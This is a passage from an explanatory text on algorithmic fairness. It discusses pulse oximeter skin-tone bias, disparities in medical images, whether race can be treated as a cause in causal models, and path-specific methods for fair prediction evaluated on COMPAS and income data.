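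Spending then understates illness in one group. Suppose equally ill patients cost $10,000 a year if they are white and $7,000 if they are Black, and the program offers extra help to anyone with a predicted cost above $8,000. Even if the program predicted every patient's cost perfectly, it would turn away all of these Black patients, and comparing its predictions with actual costs would reveal no errors.

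### Three disparities in medical images

Programs that diagnose disease from scans can suffer from both kinds of error, in the image and in the recorded diagnosis. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, distinguish three ways in which a protected attribute can become linked to the diagnosis in a set of images. Each can be fair or unfair:

| Disparity | What A influences | Fair example | Unfair example |
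|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | who in the data has the disease | older people more often have Alzheimer's disease | unequal access to skin clinics distorts how common a disease looks in each racial group |
| Presentation | how the disease looks in the image | breast cancer looks different in men and women because of tissue density | one region refers patients for ultrasound later than another |
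| Annotation | which diagnosis goes on record | doctors consider age when they diagnose osteoporosis | software that extracts diagnoses from reports works worse in Spanish than in English |

In these terms, the oximeter has a presentation disparity, because it gives different readings for the same blood oxygen level in different groups. The health-cost program had an annotation disparity.

The data alone may not show which disparity is present. Suppose 10% of the scans from one region carry a diagnosis of some disease, but only 5% of those from another. There are several possible explanations, and they call for different responses:

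- The disease may really be half as common in the second region. The program should then learn the difference, and may need to know where the patient lives.
- The clinics in the second region may have scanned many more healthy people. Collecting more data or rebalancing the sample can fix this, because a given image still means the same thing in both regions.
- Doctors in the second region may scan patients earlier, when the disease is harder to see. Rebalancing does not help, because the same faint shadow may now mean different things in the two regions. Jones and colleagues know of no general remedy except better data.
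- Whoever recorded the diagnoses may have missed half of the cases in the second region. Rebalancing would only copy the mistakes, and a test against the same records would not reveal them. Someone has to label the scans again, by one standard.

Jones and colleagues suggest judging whether a disparity is fair by imagining that the program will be used in an unbiased setting and asking whether the disparity would remain. This works for labelling mistakes, which nobody wants to preserve. It is less helpful when poverty has made one group sicker, because the difference will persist in the clinic, and deciding whether that clinic is "unbiased" again requires deciding whether the disparity is fair.

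### Removing information about the group

Trying to make a model fair by removing information about the group can create new bias, as *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) shows. Before an image model makes a prediction, it converts the scan into a list of numbers called a representation. Other software can often work out a patient's sex or race from those numbers, and many researchers have tried to train models whose representations do not reveal the group.

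Marginal invariance requires the model's representation to have the same distribution in every group, while class-conditional invariance requires this only among people with the same outcome Y. Since the model computes its prediction from the representation alone, marginal invariance guarantees statistical parity, and class-conditional invariance guarantees equalized odds.

Marginal invariance forces errors whenever a disease is more common in one group. Let π₀ and π₁ be the shares of the two groups that have the disease, and let q be the share that the model flags, which has to be the same in both. The error rate in a group is at least the difference between q and the group's true share, so the two error rates satisfy

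e₀ + e₁ ≥ |q − π₀| + |q − π₁| ≥ |π₀ − π₁|.

If 30% of one group and 10% of the other are ill, and the model flags 10% of each, it misses at least two thirds of the ill people in the first group.

Parikh and colleagues tested this on five datasets of ordinary records and two chest X-ray tasks, after removing half of the positive cases from one group to widen the difference between the groups. Two of the seven results, with gaps in percentage points, are these:

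| | Statistical parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Calibration gap | Accuracy (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch records, ordinary training | 30 | 5 | 22 | 0.90 |
| Dutch records, marginal invariance | 1 | 31 | 44 | 0.71 |
| Dutch records, class-conditional invariance | 27 | 3 | 23 | 0.89 |
| X-rays for fluid in the lungs, ordinary training | 15 | 10 | 1 | 0.84 |
| X-rays, marginal invariance | 1 | 5 | 10 | 0.83 |
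| X-rays, class-conditional invariance | 5 | 2 | 7 | 0.83 |

(The calibration gap is how much more the model overestimates or underestimates average risk in one group than in the other.)

In the Dutch records, marginal invariance replaced one gap with another of the same size and made the model much less accurate. The X-ray results were milder, with a smaller equalized odds gap and new bias only in calibration, perhaps partly because the method removed only some of the information about the patient's sex. Software could still guess sex from the X-ray representation with a score of 0.62, down from 0.98. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier successes with marginal invariance also came from incomplete removal.

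Ordinary training seems to store more about the group than a model needs, since class-conditional invariance removed some of it with little loss of accuracy. But if the ill patients in one group are more severely ill, class-conditional invariance makes them look like the milder cases in the other group. It also relies on the recorded outcome, so it cannot correct an annotation disparity. For an oximeter, the equivalent would be to make readings independent of skin tone among people with the same true saturation, which requires knowing the true saturation.

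### Better instruments, calibration and other markers

**Better instruments** remove the path A → R, so the decision doesn't need to use A. They must be tested on enough dark-skinned people with low oxygen. Martin and colleagues note that the international standard for oximeters requires data from only 10 people, has no skin-tone requirement, and measures performance only by root mean square error. Sleep Review reported that only a quarter of the summaries behind US approvals since 2016 mentioned race, ethnicity or skin colour.

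The US Food and Drug Administration proposed stricter tests in a non-binding draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025). According to Healthcare Dive, the draft recommends at least 150 participants, with at least a quarter in each of three skin-tone groups. It would allow a difference of 1.5 points in average error across a wide range of skin tones. Martin and colleagues consider that limit too lenient because it is about as large as the worst difference they found.

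New devices are arriving, but the evidence for them is limited. In *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, Pologe, You and colleagues (2025) tested a laser device on 18 people, and the team included employees of the company developing it. Pennic (2026) reported in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* that Philips won US clearance in July 2026 for a sensor it advertises as accurate to 1.6% across skin tones. That figure is a root mean square error, so it does not measure how often the sensor misses low oxygen in dark-skinned patients.

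**Group-specific calibration** adjusts the readings for each group without replacing the instrument. In the earlier example, subtracting 1.5 points from every dark-skinned patient's reading would give both groups the same 8% rate of missed cases. Like the correction for work experience in hiring, this uses the protected attribute, or something close to it, to cancel an unwanted influence.

The correction has to use skin tone, not race. In *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry*, a study of Covid patients, oximeters missed low oxygen in 21% of Hispanic patients, 18% of Black patients and 13% of white patients. A correction for Black patients alone would have left out Hispanic patients, who had the highest rate. The correction would also have to vary with the device and the true saturation, which is why Martin and colleagues decline to offer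 a single rule.

Calibration cannot remove extra scatter. If readings for dark skin had a standard deviation of 3 points instead of 2, the same subtraction would still leave 18% of low cases undetected, compared with 8% for light skin. Lowering the readings further would catch more low cases but also cause more false alarms. Calibrating the device to each patient with a blood test does not remove the scatter either. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found that readings for Black patients were both more biased and less precise. Even after a reading had closely matched a blood test, a later normal reading was less reassuring for a Black patient than for a white one.

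**A different marker** avoids the faulty instrument, as cystatin C partly did for kidney function. Sleep clinics often count a pause in breathing only if the oximeter shows a large enough drop in oxygen. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a study of two large cohorts. In each, the share of breathing events that met this standard was about 20% lower for Black participants than for white participants. When the researchers scored the events by heart rate response instead, they found no comparable gap.

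The heart-rate score was associated with heart disease or death among Black participants in both cohorts, while the oxygen-based scores had no significant association. That association is a better reason to recommend the heart-rate score than closing the gap, since a useless marker could close the gap too. Ali Azarbarzin, who led the study, does not want separate diagnostic thresholds for each race and says the measurements should be reliable for everyone.

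## Can race or sex be treated as a cause with separate paths?

Race affects a job application or a traffic stop only because people attach a meaning to it, whereas skin tone changes an oximeter reading regardless of what it means to anyone. Some scholars conclude that race cannot stand at the start of a causal graph, with arrows leading from it to schooling, neighbourhood and income. If they are right, there are no separate paths to label legitimate or discriminatory.

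An older objection is that nobody can change a person's race. In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland argued that an attribute cannot be a cause in an experiment, because a person whose attribute changed would no longer be the same unit. Being unable to run the experiment isn't decisive by itself. We know what an experiment that made people smoke would look like, even though no ethics board would allow it. The harder question is whether we can say what would stay the same if someone's race changed.

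### Schooling as a part of race

*Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) starts from the view, now common among academics, that racial categories have social rather than biological origins. Slavery, colonization, immigration law and segregated housing and schools created them, and institutions maintain them. On this view, being Black in the United States means occupying a position in that system, and skin colour is only how others recognize that position.

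If so, underfunded schools and poor neighbourhoods are part of what race is, not just effects of it. In the same way, a football team's league win consists of its results over the season. Winning may raise the team's income, but it makes no sense to ask by how much while holding every result fixed. Similarly, an analyst who changes race while holding schooling, neighbourhood and treatment by others fixed removes part of race and measures the effect of what is left.

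The natural direct effect relies on the nested counterfactual Y(1, M(0)). If belonging to group 1 partly consists of having a certain M, that counterfactual describes people who only partly belong to group 1, which would undermine the natural direct effect. Kohler-Hausmann compares this to diamond and graphite, which are both carbon. Rearranging a diamond's atoms can produce graphite, a different substance, rather than a diamond with one property changed.

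In technical terms, the objection is that race lacks modularity, which *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) describes as the ability to isolate causal effects. A long-running difficulty in health research is consistent with this objection. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* says that socio-economic position may be a confounder if researchers measure it at birth and a mediator if they measure it in adulthood. A constructivist would expect this difficulty because the graph gives race and socio-economic position separate nodes when one is part of the other, though perhaps researchers only need to date their measurements more carefully.

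### What the counterfactual leaves out

Kohler-Hausmann criticizes the common definition of racial discrimination as the effect of race alone on otherwise identical people. One problem is that researchers cannot construct the identical people. Suppose they send an employer résumés from a Black applicant and a white applicant, each listing a high-school diploma. Because governments have neglected schools in Black neighbourhoods, the employer may assume that the two diplomas represent different educations. The researchers could say that both applicants went to the same mostly white school, but the employer may then make other assumptions about how the Black applicant came to be there. To choose credentials well, the researchers have to know what each one means for each group and judge what an employer may fairly consider.

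A difference in treatment also isn't enough to show discrimination. An employer who rejects people with freckles treats otherwise identical applicants differently, but this is odd rather than discriminatory, because having freckles is not a position in society. Kohler-Hausmann imagines an island where Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement to let them pass. A visitor could establish that the capes make people step aside without knowing that some islanders were humiliating others. To call the custom discrimination, the visitor would need to know what being a Royal means there and have a moral view about how the islanders should treat one another.

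This second point about what makes discrimination wrong is convincing, but it doesn't show that the cape test is useless for finding out whether people are treated differently. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that matched-résumé studies can provide evidence of discrimination. She thinks they persuade us because we already believe that Black and white applicants with those résumés deserve the same response.

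Her argument also casts doubt on the distinction between a direct path and a path through a mediator. If attending an underfunded school is part of being Black, an employer who selects by school may be selecting by race. Hu (2024), in *What is “Race” in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?*, asks the same question about algorithms: when is a decision based on something correlated with race a decision based on race? She argues that a constructivist theory of race can answer this, but separating the causal effects of race cannot.

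Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want models that also show what a social category consists of. According to *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022), they suggest redrawing causal diagrams as "constitutive" ones. Such a diagram could help people debate which practices are unfair, but a court would still need another way to find out whether a particular employer turned someone down because of her race.

### Where the direct effect ends

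Lily Hu, a philosopher at Yale, makes a different argument against the direct effect in Phenomenal World's *Direct Effects* (2020). She compares two graphs of race and wages. One has a single arrow from race (A) to wages. The other adds the worker's position in a racially divided labour market as a mediator. People who draw different graphs can agree on every causal fact, including that the divided labour market lowers Black workers' wages. They differ only on whether to show the worker's position in that market as a separate variable or leave it in the background as part of how race works.

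Suppose Black workers earn $5 an hour less than white workers, and $4 of this is due to the divided labour market. The direct effect is $5 in the first graph and $1 in the second, which includes the labour market as a mediator. Adding more mediators might reduce it to zero, so if discrimination is defined as the direct effect, it would disappear even though no employer had changed their behaviour.

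Hu acknowledges that statisticians know adding variables changes the direct effect, but she asks what the remaining effect represents. It could be whatever the chosen mediators do not explain, but then the choice of mediators determines how much discrimination there is. It could also be racial animus, but the calculation does not show this. If employers called back more Katies than Claires, nobody would conclude that they hated Claires. When employers prefer Greg to Jamal, we suspect animus because of what we already know about race.

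The example shows that an analyst who reports a direct effect must say which mediators it excludes. The $1 is still meaningful because it is the gap between Black and white workers in the same part of the labour market, which may be what a court needs to know about an employer who didn't create the division.

Path-specific methods seem less exposed to this criticism because they explicitly require someone to choose which paths are fair. Hu discussed them in an earlier essay, *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (Phenomenal World, 2019). In one example, Jamal attends a mostly Black high school and has a grade average of 3.7, and Hu asks which white applicant he should be compared with.

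- Greg, at the same school, with 3.7
- Greg, at the same school, with 3.9, which adds that school's average gap between Black and white pupils
- Greg, at a mostly white school nearby, with 3.82, which adds the national gap

Each correction uses a real gap in grades, so the causal facts do not determine which correction is right. Hu argues that people choose among them by asking which gives a fair outcome, and questions what the causal model contributed. But learning how a gap arose can change what people think is fair, as happened with the department figures at Berkeley.

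### Changing the signal

Researchers can test whether employers discriminate by race without changing anyone's race. In a 2004 audit study, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers résumés under names that Americans associate with Black or white applicants. The names affected how often employers called applicants back. Greiner and Rubin later proposed that the cause in such a study is the employer's perception of race, which a researcher can vary.

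Weinberger (2021), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race*, prefers to say that the researchers changed a signal. The study works however many people read the résumé and whenever they noticed the name, so there is no need to locate a perception in anyone's mind. Let s(a) be a name that an applicant of race a would plausibly have. With the rest of the résumé fixed, the study estimates

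E[D | do(S = s(1))] − E[D | do(S = s(0))],

where D = 1 for a callback. The name matters only because employers take it as a sign of race. An ordinary intervention would cut the link between race and name, but here the researcher chooses the name that a change of race would have produced.

An experiment can test the effect of race by changing a signal of it, such as a name or skin colour, without reducing race to that signal. Weinberger compares race to the authenticity of a painting, which matters only because people value originals. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but a seller could list an original as a forgery and see how much less buyers offered. This would test the effect of authenticity on price, even though authenticity is different from the seller's label.

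Some tests vary whether the decision-maker can perceive a person's race or sex. Grogger and Ridgeway compared traffic stops by day and by night, assuming that police cannot see a driver's race in the dark. A wider racial gap in daylight stops is evidence that police use race in deciding whom to stop.

The remaining claim is that an employer treats people with the same recorded qualifications differently because of signs of their race. This is the direct path in the hiring graph. The name cannot replace race at the start of the other path, A → qualifications → D, because an employer's reaction to a name today did not determine where the applicant went to school. An audit study therefore can't measure how much of a hiring gap runs through qualifications. It also assumes that it is acceptable for employers to consider qualifications. Weinberger says only that, in this context, we would probably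 not call an employer who considered them discriminatory.

The signal approach also limits which mediators an analyst may hold fixed. Kohler-Hausmann describes a lawsuit in which the US government accused a North Carolina sheriff of discriminating against Latinos. In 2015 the judge rejected the government's expert analysis of 20,059 traffic stop records, partly because it did not account for factors such as drivers' attitudes towards the police. But officers observe a driver's attitude after they have seen the driver, and what they write down may reflect the driver's ethnicity. Holding such a record fixed could hide the discrimination the expert was looking for.

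Signals are harder to separate when people meet. After the first US presidential debate of 2016, academics staged a play in which actors of the opposite sex repeated Hillary Clinton's and Donald Trump's words and gestures. Many in the audience disliked the male "Clinton", who seemed to smile too much. A smile means something different on a man, so even an exact copy changed more than the candidate's sex. Weinberger concludes that there may be no meaningful answer to the question of how Clinton's sex affected her reception. The same problem would arise in a job interview if the employer judged assertiveness differently in Black and white candidates.

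*What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) raises this objection to the whole approach, arguing that perceiving someone's race is often bound up with perceiving the other features that matter to the decision. For example, changing the name at the top of a résumé may also change what the employer thinks the diploma is worth. If so, an audit study can't distinguish dislike of Black applicants from assumptions about their schools. This may not matter much for a claim of disparate treatment, since an employer who discounts a diploma because of the applicant's race is still using race.

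Some decisions involve no signal of race that researchers could change. For example, officials who decide where to send police patrols always know the racial make-up of the neighbourhoods, as Kohler-Hausmann points out, so researchers cannot compare their decisions with and without that knowledge.

### Race as a summary of other variables

Mossé and colleagues keep race itself as the cause. They treat it as a high-level variable that summarizes many lower-level ones, in the way that a gas's temperature summarizes the motion of its molecules. The analyst states which lower-level variables make up race and how their values determine it:

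A = τ(L₁, …, L_k)

The L's might include ancestry, appearance and neighbourhood, and τ is the rule that turns them into a racial category. Because τ defines what race consists of, it isn't an arrow in the causal graph. Arrows run only between A and variables outside the L's. Schooling can be part of race or a mediator, but not both, so we never have to hold part of race fixed while changing race.

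A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the list. An employer looks only at which school applicants attended, and hires 60% of those from well-funded schools and 30% of those from underfunded ones. If 80% of the white applicants and 30% of the Black applicants went to well-funded schools, the employer hires 54% of the white applicants and 39% of the Black applicants.

On a thin form of constructivism, race consists of features such as ancestry and appearance. School is then a mediator, the whole 15-point gap runs through it, and we can ask whether that path is legitimate. On a thick form, race also includes social position, and an analyst may count school as part of race. If so, there is no path through school to justify, and the gap belongs to the direct path.

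The thick form has its own problem, because the effect of race depends on which people we compare. For example, if Black applicants from well-funded schools have a 60% chance of a job, those from underfunded schools have a 30% chance, and a white applicant from a well-funded school has a 60% chance, then being Black lowers the chance by either 0 or 30 percentage points, depending on which Black applicant we choose. Similarly, the effect of raising total cholesterol depends on which kind of cholesterol increases. An analyst can still define an effect of race by choosing which people to compare, but this is much like choosing the right Greg to compare with Jamal.

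Abstraction therefore still allows any variable outside the list to be called a legitimate mediator. It doesn't settle what belongs on the list, and Mossé and colleagues expect people to challenge such assumptions on moral as well as factual grounds. Abstraction does help two people who disagree about the employer see that their disagreement is about whether school is part of race, not about what the employer did. But if the list includes schooling, neighbourhood and income, few variables will be left that could be legitimate mediators.

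### Equalizing a mediator

Another reply gives up the effect of race altogether. Benmarhnia, Hajat and Kaufman (2021), in *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research*, describe a proposal by VanderWeele and Robinson to ask how much of a disparity would remain if a mediator had the same distribution in both groups. Their example is fine-particle air pollution. With A = 1 for Black people and A = 0 for white people, the remaining disparity in a disease Y is

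Σ_z Σ_m E[Y | A = 1, m, z] · P(m | A = 0, z) · P(z | A = 1) − E[Y | A = 0].

The first term gives Black people the pollution levels of white people with the same Z. Nobody's race changes, since A only records which group a person belongs to. The calculation requires that pollution causes the disease and that no unmeasured factor influences both, but it doesn't require an account of what causes race.

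The numbers can be the same as before. In the earlier marker example, the natural direct effect was 3.6 points. Under the new reading, this is the gap that would remain after a programme that changed only the marker. A constructivist can accept this reading without agreeing that race is a cause.

An ordinary regression can get the remaining gap wrong if, for example, income differs by race and affects both pollution and health. Benmarhnia and colleagues recommend other methods for such cases, including reweighting the data. They also warn of two problems that no statistical method removes. First, closing a motorway and moving families away from it both reduce exposure, but they may affect health differently. Second, some combinations of race and circumstances are so rare that the data include almost nobody with them. In one study of preterm birth, segregation and poverty overlapped so much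 that estimates of their separate effects rested on little or no data.

Kohler-Hausmann's deeper objection is that race and health might be related differently if Black and white families had the same incomes and neighbourhoods, because such a change might alter what it means to be Black. The objection is strong against predictions about equalizing wealth across a whole country, but much weaker against a forecast of what air filters would do in one city's schools, because filters would hardly change the meaning of race.

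The objection therefore doesn't rule out claims about how to reduce a gap, as long as the change is modest and someone could make it. The calculation doesn't show whether the pollution was unjust or whether the remaining 3.6 points are discrimination. The objection also doesn't apply to Jackson's allowable variables or to disparate-impact claims under Title VII, because neither requires an effect of race.

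### Sex, age and ancestry

Researchers can often study the biological side of sex separately. A doctor can change a patient's hormone levels, so a path from sex through hormones to a disease doesn't depend on a theory of social categories. But in hiring, sex raises much the same problems as race. Kohler-Hausmann imagines sending a man and a woman to interviews in identical skirts. If the employer prefers the woman, it may be because the man broke a rule about how men should dress. Whether that counts as sex discrimination depends on whether employers should be free to enforce the rule.

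Mossé and colleagues likewise distinguish discrimination based on an attribute from discrimination based on the norms attached to it. An employer who fires a man for being married to a man might have kept a woman married to a man, which suggests sex discrimination. The same employer might also have fired a woman married to a woman, which suggests discrimination only against gay people. If both counterfactuals are true, the facts about the employer do not determine which comparison to use. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court ruled that firing someone for being gay is sex discrimination, which fits the first comparison.

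Age in years is easier to define, because it isn't made up of things like schooling or neighbourhood, and we can observe the same person at different ages. But "pensioner" is partly a legal status, as in Mr James's swimming pool case. We also can't hold some mediators fixed while age changes. No 25-year-old has 30 years of work experience, so the direct effect of being 25 instead of 55 is undefined for people with that much experience.

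The objection is weakest for genetic ancestry. The path from the APOL1 gene to kidney failure, for example, doesn't depend on what race is. Parents pass on gene variants regardless of how society views them, and siblings often inherit different variants by chance, so researchers can compare people from the same family.

Using one variable for both ancestry and social position causes problems for mediation analysis. *The Mediating Role of Systemic Inflammation and Moderating Role of Race/Ethnicity* examines whether inflammation, measured by the blood protein CRP, helps explain racial gaps in dementia. A gene variant, APOE-ε4, is linked to both CRP and dementia and is more common among the study's Black participants. The researchers considered a graph with an arrow from race to the variant. The third assumption of the mediation formula fails in that graph, so they checked their results with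 the randomized analogues of the natural effects.

If race is a social position, the arrow from race to the genetic variant is a mistake, because being treated as Black doesn't change anyone's genes. The variant is correlated with race through ancestry, which makes it a confounder. An analyst who has recorded the variant can adjust for it in the usual way, and it no longer violates the third assumption.

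## How is a prediction built that keeps only the legitimate paths, and what does that cost?

Suppose an employer or a hospital has agreed on which paths are legitimate and wants a program that uses only those. The training data reflect every path, so an ordinary program will learn from the illegitimate ones too. The three main ways to prevent this are to constrain the program while fitting it, correct each person's record before scoring it, and rewrite the training data.

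### Fitting under a constraint

Statisticians often fit a model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the recorded data most probable. Nabi and Shpitser do the same, but consider only parameters that keep the forbidden effect small:

maximize L(θ) subject to ε₁ ≤ PSE(θ) ≤ ε₂

Here L(θ) is the likelihood of the data under the parameters θ. PSE(θ) is the path-specific effect along the forbidden paths, which the analyst calculates with, for example, the mediation formula. The bounds ε₁ and ε₂ set how much of that effect to tolerate.

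They tried this on the COMPAS data, treating prior convictions as a legitimate mediator and forbidding only the direct path from race to the prediction. Without a constraint, changing a defendant's race from white to Black multiplied the predicted odds of reoffending by 1.3. When they required this factor to lie between 0.95 and 1.05, accuracy fell from 67.8% to 66.4%. Leaving race out of the model instead lowered accuracy to 64.0%.

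In a linear model without interactions, forcing the direct effect to zero is the same as leaving A out. In more flexible models, the constraint applies only to the average direct effect, so positive and negative effects can cancel. In the marker example, a score could give carriers in group 1 eight points more than carriers in group 0, and non-carriers two points less. Since 20% of group 0 carry the marker, the average direct effect would be 0.2 × 8 − 0.8 × 2 = 0, even though both carriers and non-carriers would be scored differently depending on their group.

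Scoring new people is harder because the constraint can change the model of the mediator as well as the model of the outcome, while a new applicant's mediator value still comes from the unconstrained distribution. When the constraint changes the mediator model, Nabi and Shpitser ignore the applicant's own value and average the prediction over the constrained model's distribution of mediator values. In the marker example, everyone in a group would then get the same score, whether or not they carry the marker. The score would reflect the legitimate path only through a group average, the same limitation that made race a poor stand-in for APOL1.

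Nabi and Shpitser consider some loss of information unavoidable, because that information reflects an unfair world. On a standard dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000, accuracy fell from 82% to 72% when they forbade the direct path from sex and all paths through marital status.

### Correcting the record

Chiappa and Gillam correct values in each person's record, such as technical hobbies, and leave the fitted model unchanged. They also have to correct variables that a forbidden link affects only through other variables.

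For example, suppose a program scores applicants on years of experience (X) and training courses (T). Women have three years less experience than equally educated men, and the employer regards this difference as unfair. Each year of experience brings two courses. Women also take one course more than equally experienced men, and the employer accepts that difference as legitimate. With A = 1 for women, and education held fixed,

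X = x₀ − 3A + N_X

T = t₀ + A + 2X + N_T

A woman has 8 years of experience and 15 courses. The correction takes three steps:

1. Work out N_X and N_T, the parts of her record that the model does not explain.
2. Recalculate her experience without the forbidden link, which gives 8 + 3 = 11 years.
3. Recalculate her courses from the corrected experience, keeping the legitimate link from sex to courses and her own N_T. This gives 15 + 2 × 3 = 21 courses.

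At two points per year and one per course, her score rises from 31 to 43. Correcting only her experience would have raised it to 37, because the missing years also left her with six fewer courses.

Relationships in real data are rarely linear, so Chiappa and Gillam replace N_X and N_T with hidden factors, and the linear equations with neural networks. The program estimates which values of the hidden factors are likely given a person's record, draws many samples of them, and runs each sample through the model with A set to its baseline value along the forbidden links. The prediction is the average of the resulting outputs.

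This correction can fail if the model is wrong. For example, if the effect of sex on experience depends on age and the model leaves that out, the hidden factor will absorb the missing effect, and the correction will keep it in the prediction as if it were the applicant's own merit. Chiappa and Gillam therefore add a penalty during training if the hidden factors have different distributions for men and women.

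The penalty can also reduce accuracy. On the income data, the corrected predictions were 80.2% accurate after 8,000 training steps, 79.4% after 15,000 and 74.0% after 20,000. The paper describes the last figure as no better than that of a dummy classifier, which ignores people's records. Nabi and Shpitser's 72% was no better either. On a smaller dataset of German loan applicants, the correction did not measurably reduce accuracy, which was 76% with and without it.

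### Keeping each person's rank

Fairadapt, which Drago Plečko and Nicolai Meinshausen published in 2020, rewrites the data before anyone trains a program on them. As *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* describes it, the method goes through the variables in causal order and gives each person a new value at the same rank as before. For the forbidden link from sex to experience, with m for education, a woman's new value is

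X′ = Q₀(F₁(X | m) | m).

F₁ gives her rank among women with the same education, and Q₀ gives the experience of the man at that rank among men with that education. If 8 years puts her at the 70th percentile of female graduates, and the male graduate at the 70th percentile has 12 years, her adjusted experience is 12 years. The linear correction would have given her 11, because it adds three years to every woman's experience regardless of how widely experience varies within each group.

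The method then adapts her courses. It takes her rank in courses among women with her education and 8 years of experience, and finds the value at that rank among people with 12 years. It uses men for this second group if the direct link from sex to courses is forbidden, and women if the link is legitimate. The analyst can train any ordinary program on the adapted data.

No data can confirm that a woman at the 70th percentile would also have been at the 70th percentile as a man. In the earlier case where half of each sex had a degree, keeping ranks means assuming that sex affected no one's education, but the data would look the same if sex had affected everyone's. Chiappa and Gillam make a similar assumption when they carry N_X over unchanged.

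### How much may a legitimate path carry?

Removing the forbidden paths doesn't determine how strongly the program should respond to the legitimate ones. Take the marker example again, with equally large groups. Suppose the path through the marker is legitimate and the direct path is forbidden. Each of these four scores depends only on the marker:

| How the score treats the direct path | Score without marker | Score with marker | Group 0 average | Group 1 average | Gap |
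|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes it at group 0 | 10% | 30% | 14% | 20% | 6 points |
| Averages the two groups | 11% | 35% | 15.8% | 23% | 7.2 points |
| Omits group from the model | 10.8% | 37.1% | 16.0% | 24.0% | 7.9 points |
| Fixes it at group 1 | 12% | 40% | 17.6% | 26% | 8.4 points |

(Chiappa and Gillam averaged over men and women in one experiment because neither sex could serve as a neutral baseline.)

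The model that omits group has a wider gap than the even average because it attributes some of the direct effect of group to the marker. It does this because five sevenths of the carriers belong to group 1, which has the extra risk. Omitting group therefore doesn't fully remove the direct effect from the predictions.

The choice of group at which to fix the direct path also affects the average score. The true average risk is 20%. Fixing the path at group 0 gives an average score of 17%, and fixing it at group 1 gives 21.8%. A hospital that used the group 0 scores to plan its services would prepare for too few patients.

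A score could also exaggerate the gap between groups. If it gave carriers 90% and everyone else 0%, the gap would be 27 points, more than twice the true gap of 12. The sceptic would still accept the score, because the only path from group to score runs through a legitimate mediator.

*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* proposes a rule for this. Plečko and Bareinboim require the effect of A on the prediction to be zero along forbidden paths. Along legitimate paths, it must equal the effect of A on the true outcome:

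effect of A on Ŷ along the path = effect of A on Y along the path

This rules out the exaggerated score but leaves two possible answers, 6 points and 8.4, because the marker has two effects on the true outcome. The paper's definition gives 8.4 points with group 0 as the baseline and 6 with the other group, so someone has to choose the baseline. The model that omits group fails with either choice.

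Like equalized odds, the rule relies on an accurate record of the outcome. If Y is re-arrest, the program has to reproduce any effect of uneven police patrols that runs along a legitimate path.

### Between two kinds of parity

The rule connects statistical parity with predictive parity, a criterion that had seemed irreconcilable with it. Predictive parity applies the sufficiency condition for markers to the score itself:

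P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, A = 1), for every ŷ

Both can hold only in degenerate cases, such as when the groups do not differ in the outcome. A simple linear case shows why. Suppose belonging to group 1 raises the outcome by t, the score passes on only s of this, and the score captures everything else about each person:

Y = tA + U

Ŷ = sA + U

The average scores differ by s. Now compare two people with the same score, one from each group. The person in group 1 got s points from group membership, so that person's U must be lower by s. Group membership raises the person's outcome by t, which leaves a difference of t − s. The two gaps therefore add up to the true gap:

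s + (t − s) = t

If all paths are forbidden, s = 0 and the score satisfies statistical parity. If all are legitimate, s = t and the score satisfies predictive parity. Any other choice usually gives something in between. Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that choosing between the two criteria means choosing which paths count as business necessity.

Although the conflict remains, this moves the argument to a more useful question. People can debate whether prior convictions are a fair basis for a prediction more easily than they can debate two formulas.

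Passing the rule's test does not guarantee predictive parity, because the test compares only average effects. Suppose everyone in group 0 has a 10% risk and everyone in group 1 has a 20% risk. A score randomly assigns 5% to half of group 0 and 15% to the rest, and assigns 15% to half of group 1 and 25% to the rest. The gap between the groups' average scores is 10 points, the same as the gap in the true outcome. But among people who score 15%, those in group 1 have twice the risk of those in group 0.

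### COMPAS under the rule

Plečko and Bareinboim tested COMPAS on the assumption that a court allowed differences due to age and sex but forbade the direct effect of race and the effect through criminal history. They compared the true outcome, COMPAS's predictions and new predictions they made with fairadapt. The figures below are contributions to the gap between non-white and white people, in percentage points with 95% intervals. Positive numbers mean a higher rate for non-white people.

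| Part of the gap | Reoffending | COMPAS | Adapted predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct (forbidden) | −0.1 ± 2.6 | 6.0 ± 3.0 | −0.7 ± 1.1 |
| Through criminal history (forbidden) | 5.1 ± 1.2 | 7.7 ± 1.5 | 0.3 ± 2.0 |
| Through age and sex (allowed) | 3.2 ± 1.5 | 3.8 ± 1.6 | 2.8 ± 1.2 |

COMPAS fails on both forbidden paths, while the adapted predictions show no clear effect along either. On the allowed path, neither set of predictions differs significantly from the true outcome. (The three parts for COMPAS add up to about 17 points, well above the 9-point gap given earlier for the tool, perhaps because the analyses define a high-risk score differently.)

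A court that accepted criminal history as legitimate would still have reason to object to the tool, because it transmits 7.7 points along that path, about 50% more than the 5.1 points in actual reoffending. Most path-based definitions would not count this excess as unfair, because they don't limit how large a difference a legitimate path can transmit.

COMPAS can show a direct effect of 6 points even though, according to Nabi and Shpitser, it doesn't take race as an input. It uses information about defendants' families and social circumstances, which the graph leaves out, so any influence of race through those inputs counts as direct. Missing mediators may also explain why Nabi and Shpitser found a direct effect of race on reoffending and Plečko and Bareinboim did not. The first analysis included only prior convictions as a mediator, while the second also included juvenile offences and the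 degree of the charge.

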